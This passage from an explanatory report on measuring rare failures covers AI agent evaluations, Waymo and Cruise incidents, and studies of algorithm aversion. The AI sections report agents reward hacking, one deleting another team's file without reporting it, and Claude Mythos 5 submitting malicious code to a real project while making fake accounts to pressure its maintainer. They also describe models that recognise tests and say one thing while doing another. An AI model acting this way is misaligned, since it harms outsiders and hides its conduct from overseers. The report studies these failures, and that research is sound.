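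The method found more than 70,000 scenarios with substantial disagreement. To test whether disagreement pointed to real faults, the researchers checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five models broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often in high-disagreement scenarios as in others. In some of these scenarios two rules conflicted, and in others a rule was too vague to settle the case. The AI judges that assessed the answers agreed with one another only moderately, possibly because the rules were vague.

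The method can't find a mistake that every model makes, because twelve identical wrong answers have a standard deviation of 0. Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so shared mistakes are likely. Disagreement between models is a good way to decide what to read first, but low disagreement is no evidence that an answer is right.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its tracker with 17 tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, or crosses a boundary to finish it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and did not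 report it.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%. Four models with downloadable weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

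The differences between neighbouring models on this list are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which includes or comes close to the best Gemini 4 models. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

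A model that rarely cheats can still be unsafe in other ways. On the tracker's test, Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that agents read.

### Why a test rate is not a rate in use

The tracker's figure is an equally weighted average of the rates from 25 scenarios. Like the print-only invoice program's 99% accuracy, it can hide failures concentrated in one place. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheated in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24.

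To get the rate in ordinary use, the tester needs the exposure, which is how often the product meets each situation. If $w_i$ is the share of tasks in use that resemble scenario $i$, and $c_i$ is the agent's cheating rate in that scenario, then

$$\text{cheating rate in use} = \sum_i w_i\,c_i$$

The tracker in effect sets every $w_i$ to 1/25. An invented example with two scenarios shows that different weights can reverse a ranking:

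| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating rate in scenario 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Cheating rate in scenario 2 | 0% | 20% |
| Average with equal weights | 25% | 15% |
| Rate in use if 90% of tasks resemble scenario 2 | 5% | 19% |

Most real tasks may resemble neither scenario. Testers choose scenarios where they expect trouble, so failures are usually rarer in use than in tests. If one task in 1,000 gave Gemini 3.8 Flash an opportunity like those in the tracker, and it never cheated otherwise, it would cheat on about 0.06% of tasks. A proper calculation would require knowing how often real tasks offer such opportunities, and nobody has published those figures. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

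Published rates of cheating on hacking exercises differ more than a hundredfold. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 37.1% of successful runs by 22 models involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. It cites earlier audits that found 0.3% and 3.4%. The 0.3% came from NIST, the US standards agency, which looked for runs in which an agent solved one of 40 tasks with an answer it found online. NIST identified three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. It counted cheating as a share of all runs, while Kouremetis counted it as a share of successful ones. The models, tasks and definitions of cheating also differed, so all the figures could be correct.

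Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions lowered the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often under them. This is weak evidence that the instructions backfired, because each model tried each task only once per set of instructions (23 tasks, three sets of instructions and 22 models account for all 1,518 runs). As the repeated runs of GPT-5 mini showed, many results change between runs even when nothing else does.

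An agent's earlier experience can also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents working on a new problem with no record of anyone else's attempts. Of those that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. A test that runs each agent alone and with no history can therefore understate how often it would cheat in a team.

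### Replaying a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It gave agents a hacking exercise with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5, which leaves one among the other 79. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected with the exercise, and made fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

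Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI with a method close to the controlled tests described earlier:

1. Take the summary of its earlier work that the agent was relying on just before it submitted the code. Agents on long tasks use such summaries because the full record is too long to process at once. Reword the parts that wrongly describe real people as simulated.
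2. Add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer is a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection is real.
3. Let the agent continue for up to 50 turns while another model simulates the response to everything it does, so that nothing reaches the internet.
4. Separately, give the agent the same summary and ask whether continuing would harm a real person and whether the exercise allows it.

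The researchers ran step 3 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, for a total of 225 runs per model.

The added facts about the victim changed how Mythos 5 described the attack when asked, but did not stop it from attacking. With about four additions, it said more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate at 89% or more by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, which had a large effect. It continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

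This mismatch between what models say and what they do is a serious problem for tests that rely on a model's account of what it would do. On this evidence, Mythos 5 would have looked safe on a questionnaire about the situation in which it attacked. Five other models often continued the attack after saying that continuing would harm real people. For three of the five, the mismatch largely disappeared when they were asked whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends on the wording of the question. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

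Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and Mythos 5 gave them most often. For example, it took signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use one. In some answers it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence indirect.

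### An automated audit of 100 scenarios

The replays all came from one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues used their own version of Petri to look for the same behaviour elsewhere:

1. An automated process wrote 100 varied scenarios. Each gave the agent a hacking exercise with a stated target that it was allowed to attack.
2. Each run began with a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. This put the agent under pressure to try something else.
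3. Claude Opus 5 acted as the auditor and simulated every system that the agent used.
4. The researchers ran each scenario two to five times per model.
5. Opus 5 then classified how far each run had gone through five stages, from looking into an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code to one.
6. For runs that stopped short, the researchers analysed the agent's written reasoning to find out why.

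The table gives the share of runs that reached the last stage:

| Model | Runs | Reached the last stage | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Not allowed, or harmful |
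| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Not allowed, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to. A more capable model that behaved like GPT-5.5 might succeed. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached, before the test was over, the limit on how much text the model could process.

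GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never reached the final stage of the attack in the audit, but both often continued the attack in the replays. The audit required an agent to start the attack itself and reach the final stage, while the replays began with an attack already under way and counted preparation as continuing it. The audit is therefore better evidence of whether a model will start an attack, and the replays are better evidence of whether it will stop one.

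### When models recognise the test

Critics can object that ordinary users don't switch off the safety filters, set a hacking exercise and hand over a record of failed attempts. A model may also show test recognition, meaning that it notices or says that it is probably being tested, and this can bias the result in either direction. If the model thinks its victims are simulated, it has less reason for restraint, so the test may overstate the danger. If it thinks someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test will then understate the danger.

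Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of recognition. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses from its tools were fabricated, so its 32% may be higher than it would be on the real internet. It still broke the limits of its task, whatever it believed about the tools. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, but it identified a conduct test 45% of the time when asked about the purpose afterwards. Newer Claude models raised that possibility much more often and attacked much less. The researchers could not tell whether those models had become safer or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

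Hiding a test from an AI system is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this, and had inferred who one of its human operators was. Developers may also train models on situations like those in the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' published tests of conduct.

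The objection is a strong reason not to treat a low failure rate as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to dismiss a bad result, because models also mistake real situations for tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model reasoned that it was in a simulation during real work inside the company. At that rate, the model would doubt that its surroundings were real in 7,600 of a million sessions, and it would be dangerous in those sessions if it were careless whenever it thought nothing was real.

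Unlikely situations occur when a system is run enough times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave them real access. A critic might have rejected this scenario as contrived if a tester had proposed it.

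The rate of these incidents depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found three among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found those three and the fourth, but nothing else as severe. That is one in 120 million, though Claude probably had no opportunity to cause such an incident in most of those transcripts. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, so the rate among misconfigured tests must have been higher than either figure. None of this can be used to calculate how often such incidents happen when customers use Claude.

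Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real usage. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI describes taking past ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply, and having a new model write a replacement. An automated judge then checks the new replies for misconduct. Because everything before the reply comes from a real conversation, the new model has few clues that it is being tested. The method also samples situations roughly as often as they occur, so its failure rates are much closer to those in actual use than an average over invented scenarios.

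These evaluations revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while giving the user the impression that it had searched for information, a fault that few people would have thought to write a scenario for. OpenAI has since extended the approach to agents, using records of its own staff's work with its coding tool. Testing agents this way is harder because the tester has to simulate how files and programs would respond to actions that the old model never took.

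Even a large realistic sample will probably miss the rarest dangerous situations, and forecasts from small test sets cannot make up for kinds of situation that the sample lacks. Invented scenarios can include a dangerous situation every time, but they are less realistic and do not show how often it occurs. A tester can compromise by starting from a real record and changing a few details, as AISI did in its replays. Even then, GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues excluded the model from their main analysis of the replays.

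## What driverless cars did in situations they rarely meet

A product's operating record can reveal failures that no tester imagined, because even a realistic test contains only the situations that testers put into it. Driverless taxis are unusually well documented. US operators must report crashes and safety defects to the federal government, and bus cameras and bystanders film much of what those reports don't cover. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest US fleet. Its cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers, but they have driven past stopped school buses and entered a flooded road, and large numbers of them have blocked streets.

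### Crash rates over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes they had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, as a number and a percentage. The counts below follow from those figures:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
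|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties, and cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo's researchers made three adjustments to keep the comparison fair:

- They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary greatly between neighbourhoods.
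- They counted the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by every vehicle's miles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.
- They raised the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Waymo's own staff led this work, but journals reviewed the methods and anyone can download the data. Insurance claims give similar results. A 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, and its results are consistent with these findings. There is therefore good evidence for a large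 reduction in ordinary injury crashes.

The evidence is weaker for conditions the cars rarely meet. The data leave out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Rare outcomes are also hard to measure. The cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles to detect a difference. Its total mileage is still just short of the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed.

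These figures also count only crashes. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds to Waymo's mileage but not to its crashes, so the trip slightly lowers the company's crash rate.

### Cars that drove past stopped school buses

In Texas, a driver who meets a school bus with its red lights flashing must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars were supposed to do this, but they also had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo explained how the two came into conflict in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives this sequence:

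1. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. It reached most of the fleet in mid-September.
2. A car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus.
3. The new predictions sometimes led the software to classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car moved off to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

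The feature was older than the August release, but the cars had not behaved this way until then. Testing the new prediction method on its own might have shown only an improvement, and a test that ended as soon as the car stopped for the bus would also have missed the failure.

The first case Waymo knows of happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then kept going. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after news coverage of a case in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated every car between November 5 and 17. On December 10 it filed a recall, which for software means reporting a safety defect and correcting it with an update. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the defect. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

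Austin's school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, counted more violations. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the district's figure of 19 in an email asking Waymo whether it would stop driving at school times or file a recall. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that five of the 19 came after Waymo told the district on November 5 that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because some cars did not receive them until November 17. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, and the about five additional violations are stronger evidence because they came after every car had the new software.

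In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot and tested them for four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. Two or three more violations followed the test. Even 100 correct stops in that time would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, and a parking lot lacks the traffic that might have triggered the fault.

On January 12, 2026, a car failed for a different reason, a remote assistant's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.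 Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

The November update could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and the person who answered made the mistake. Pan and colleagues count a system as successful when it passes a doubtful case to a human, but that helps only if the human answers correctly.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after November 17, 2025, when the last car received the update. This implies that NHTSA knows of more incidents than the public list shows. At least 14 of Austin's first 19 violations came before November 5, 2025, so if NHTSA counted them, it must know of at least 15 incidents after the update. Austin's published total allows for at most ten in that period.

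NHTSA's query into Waymo's school bus violations covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA also opened an investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA has to establish whether the first fix was inadequate and whether later changes worked.

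### Violations per bus

A count of violations becomes a failure rate only when someone divides it by the exposure, which here is the number of stopped school buses that the cars met. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, quotes a statement in which Waymo claimed "material improvement" since its update. An invented example shows that this could be true even while violations rose:

| | Before the update | After the update |
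|---|---|---|
| Stopped buses met | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Buses passed illegally | 20 | 30 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 0.6% |

Neither that statement nor the recall report gives the number of buses met, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The missing number also makes the months without a citation hard to interpret. If the cars have met 300 stopped buses since March without passing one, their failure rate could be as high as 1%. If they have met 30,000, it could be no higher than 0.01%. These months also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car that passes a bus that has no camera may never be cited.

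Miles driven are a useful measure of exposure for crashes in general. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares the raw count of reported driverless car incidents with the rate per million miles driven in California. The count was nearly flat and the rate fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The rate is also unreliable because the incidents came from several states while the miles came only from California. For incidents involving school buses, miles are a poor measure of exposure because a car can drive all night without meeting one.

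The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports three Waymo recalls since December 2025, compared with three in the previous 22 months. Over roughly the same period, the fleet grew from about 700 cars to nearly 4,000. More driving uncovers more kinds of fault, so the rise in recalls does not show that the software got worse. A Waymo spokesperson said the rate of edge cases was falling, but gave no figures.

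### The flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Nobody was hurt.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that may cause a car on faster roads to slow for a flooded lane without stopping. A car that does this has detected the water but responded wrongly, so it would pass a test that measured only detection.

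The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. Waymo again reported that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. The school bus fault came from one update and appeared within weeks, but the flood fault may have been present for up to four years before a car met the conditions that exposed it. A clean record during those years would have mainly reflected how seldom the cars met deep water on fast roads.

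On the day of the incident, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its cars' maps to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This made a repeat less likely but did not make the cars stop for floodwater, so a car may still drive into a flood that wasn't predicted. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on May 11 in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

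Some Waymo cars entered closed construction zones on freeways. One passenger told The New York Times that in May 2026 his Waymo had swerved through traffic cones and accelerated in a closed lane while police shouted at it to stop. Waymo recalled the software on some cars and took its vehicles off freeways while it worked on a fix. By late summer it had resumed freeway trips in four areas.

### Why one error affects the whole fleet

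Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault in one is usually present in all the others, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the school bus law affects only one car. The August 2025 release spread the school bus fault to most of the fleet within about a month. Shared software also lets Waymo distribute corrections quickly, and it updated more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks.

The school bus violations happened one at a time, as different cars met different buses. A shared fault is more disruptive when many cars meet the same trigger at once. For example, suppose two cities each have 1,000 driverless taxis, and any given car stalls on one day in 1,000. In the first city the stalls are independent, so about one car stalls each day, and ten or more stall on the same day only about once in 9 million days. In the second city the stalls share a single cause, so all 1,000 cars stall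 on the same day about once every three years. The cars are equally reliable on average in both cities, but a tow truck company could handle the stalls only in the first.

Most real fleets fall between these extremes. If each of $N$ cars stalls with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number that stall is

$$\mathrm{Var} = N\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

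With 1,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large as it would be if the cars were independent. The factor in square brackets also reduces the value of a test set full of similar prompts. A company cannot measure $\rho$ by testing cars one at a time, however many it tests.

When the power went out in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's driverless cars had a rule to ask staff for confirmation at some dark traffic lights. Waymo explained that the rule dated from its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. If the 800 or so cars in the affected area had all asked the 70 or so remote assistants for help at once, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the last car would have waited nearly six minutes. Many cars would then have had to ask again at the next dark light.

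According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services. Besides delaying the ambulance, Waymo's cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo later gave its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections with fewer requests. When city supervisors questioned the company in March, it would not tell them how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote assistant.

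In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith draws attention to what a car does while it waits for an answer. If the car pulls over or keeps moving safely, a slow reply delays its passenger, but if it stops in a traffic lane, everyone behind it has to wait too. Smith wants the industry's definition of a safe stop to set a minimum standard that rules out simply pausing in the road.

Many Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks. Waymo had prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency centre, limiting where people could order cars, and having a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles. Reports of stalled cars still began more than two hours before the show. Several ran out of battery in traffic that also kept tow trucks from reaching them. Some drivers sat behind Waymo cars for more than three hours.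 At least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire.

That night, the cars' problems made one another worse. Stalled cars slowed traffic, which kept other cars on the road until their batteries ran down. A simulation of a single car in a crowd would not have reproduced this, even with perfect models of pedestrians and fireworks. Waymo said several factors had caused the disruption and acknowledged that its cars had contributed to congestion in one neighbourhood. The record does not show how bad the traffic would have been without Waymo's cars.

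Like Waymo, the Chinese company Baidu has had a fleet-wide failure. The Next Web reports that a system malfunction in April 2026 stopped more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in traffic in Wuhan.

Officials have begun to ask for evidence about such events. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California to set standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events, writing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough." Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, wrote in July 2026 that driverless cars had shown a clear pattern of interfering with emergency workers, and that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. Large crowds are also routine in a big city, even if an individual car seldom meets one.

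### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

Philip Koopman argues that a good average safety record does not excuse an avoidable failure in a specific situation. By his standard, a robotaxi should behave "at least as safely as a careful and competent human ..." in every situation, and passing a stopped school bus fails that test. Once Waymo's cars started committing this violation, he writes, the company should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operating conditions until it could prove that it had solved the problem.

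The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon on school days. Waymo declined, although it later restricted its cars within a day of the San Antonio flood. It probably responded differently partly because the district's request would have closed the service for more than eight hours each school day. But Koopman points out that Waymo had less disruptive options, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops at the times when buses use them.

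Waymo has responded mainly by citing its safety record. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that when the company announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. He also said that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The pedestrian figure is relevant because the main danger when a car passes a stopped school bus is hitting a child. But it averages over all encounters with pedestrians, and very few of those involve children leaving a bus, so the cars could be much worse than a careful driver around school buses without noticeably changing the figure.

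Koopman also objects that most of Waymo's miles came from older software, so they are weak evidence about the version now on the road. Waymo answers that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for firm statistics, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that each new release has its own safety review. The second point has become stronger because Waymo's total rose by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, nearly a fifth of all the miles it had ever driven.

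Koopman is still right about sudden new faults. The August 2025 release introduced one into a fleet with an excellent record, and no one could have predicted it by driving more miles on the old software. The fault had little visible effect on the crash figures, which showed 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers through March 2026 and 95% fewer through June. The safety review of new releases was supposed to catch such faults before they reached the road, but it missed this one. NHTSA found that most incidents came after the fix, which is further evidence of a weakness in that process.

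His comparison with human drivers is less convincing. He counts 24 violations among roughly 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, and estimates about 1 per 100 human-driven cars. But a taxi that works all day meets more school buses than a private car does, and if it met about ten times as many, the violation rates per bus would be similar. However, the Waymo count covers only part of a school year, which makes Waymo look better than it should. Waymo could settle this by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars meet.

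Koopman told The New York Times that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation", so cars often do not request help when they need it. That describes the car in the construction zone and the one that drove over a lit firework, but not the best-documented failures. In San Antonio, the car detected the floodwater. On January 12, the car sent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. During the power cut, the cars requested help more often than the staff could answer. These failures came after the cars had detected something unusual, so better detection alone would not have prevented them.

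After the power cut, he also said that regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and overload phone networks at the same time, so a fix designed for dark traffic lights might not be enough.

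### The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) owned, was Waymo's main US competitor until a single crash in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

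Engineers at the consulting firm Exponent later found that the software had misread the collision as a side impact and had lost track of where she was. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact because it clears the road, but here the car should have stayed still, and pulling over made her injuries worse. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance of even one such crash over that distance was at most 40%.

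Much of the damage to trust came from how Cruise handled the crash. Early public accounts described the first impact but not the dragging. When Cruise staff met regulators the next day, they tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later.

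In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. It cut about a quarter of its staff the following month. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Waymo's cars broke the school bus law at least 24 times in Austin, and regulators let the service continue. No child was hurt, and Waymo described the fault to NHTSA in its own recall report, although Koopman says the description does not match videos in which cars never visibly slowed. In Cruise's case, someone was severely injured and regulators lost confidence in what the company told them. With only two companies to compare, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

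Cruise returned to the road with human safety drivers in 2024 but never restarted its driverless taxi service. GM stopped funding the service that December, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

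## Experiments on how people respond to AI errors

An experiment can separate causes that a comparison of Cruise and Waymo cannot. The researcher assigns participants to groups at random and decides which errors each group sees, so if the groups behave differently, the errors are probably the reason. But most participants use the product for less than an hour and have only a few dollars at stake.

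### Losing confidence after seeing an error

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), university students looked at slides of army land and judged, with the help of an automated aid, whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

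Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, measured what this loss of confidence costs. Algorithm aversion is their name for choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. They ran five experiments with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Four of the five experiments had this design:

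1. Assign each participant at random to one of four groups. One group sees the model's practice predictions and the true results, another makes its own predictions and sees the results, another does both, and the last does neither.
2. Ask each participant to choose whether the model or a human will make the predictions that determine their bonus. The human is usually the participant, and in one experiment is somebody else.
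3. Pay the bonus according to how accurate the chosen predictions are.

In all four experiments, people who had seen the model's predictions chose it less often than people who had not, even though the model was more accurate than the humans in every experiment. Human errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students, and 90% to 97% larger in two experiments on ranking US states by airline passengers. Of the people who saw both sets of practice predictions, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments.

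People reacted differently to human errors. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four experiments, but seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one.

Some of the lost confidence was reasonable, because the model for the students did worse than people might expect of a sophisticated model. Its predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average, while always answering 50 would have been off by 25 if the students' percentiles were spread evenly. In the first experiment, the model earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so it came within five percentiles of the truth only 18% of the time. But people were wrong to conclude that their own predictions were the better choice, because those earned only $1.38. Most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human still chose the human.

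The airline model was much more accurate, with an average error of about four places out of 50, but people were still less willing to use it after watching it perform. Their confidence in it fell from about 3.7 to 3.35 on a five-point scale in the larger of the two airline experiments, a smaller drop than the fall from 3.1 to 2.6 in the first experiment on students. Participants in these experiments had to either rely on the model entirely or not use it at all, while users of a real product can often keep it for some tasks and drop it for others.

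Trust also depends on which tasks the product fails at. In experiments on target detection, some people used an automated aid that missed easy targets, and others used one that missed difficult targets. People whose aid failed on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult ones, where they most needed help, and their overall performance suffered. It made little difference whether the aid missed a target or raised a false alarm. These people treated their aid as less useful than one that misses only difficult targets, although it is more useful, because a person can find the easy targets without help.

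### Why an easy mistake seems more telling

There is a good reason to judge a failure on an easy task more harshly. Suppose a system is equally likely to be good or bad. The chance that it is good after one failure is

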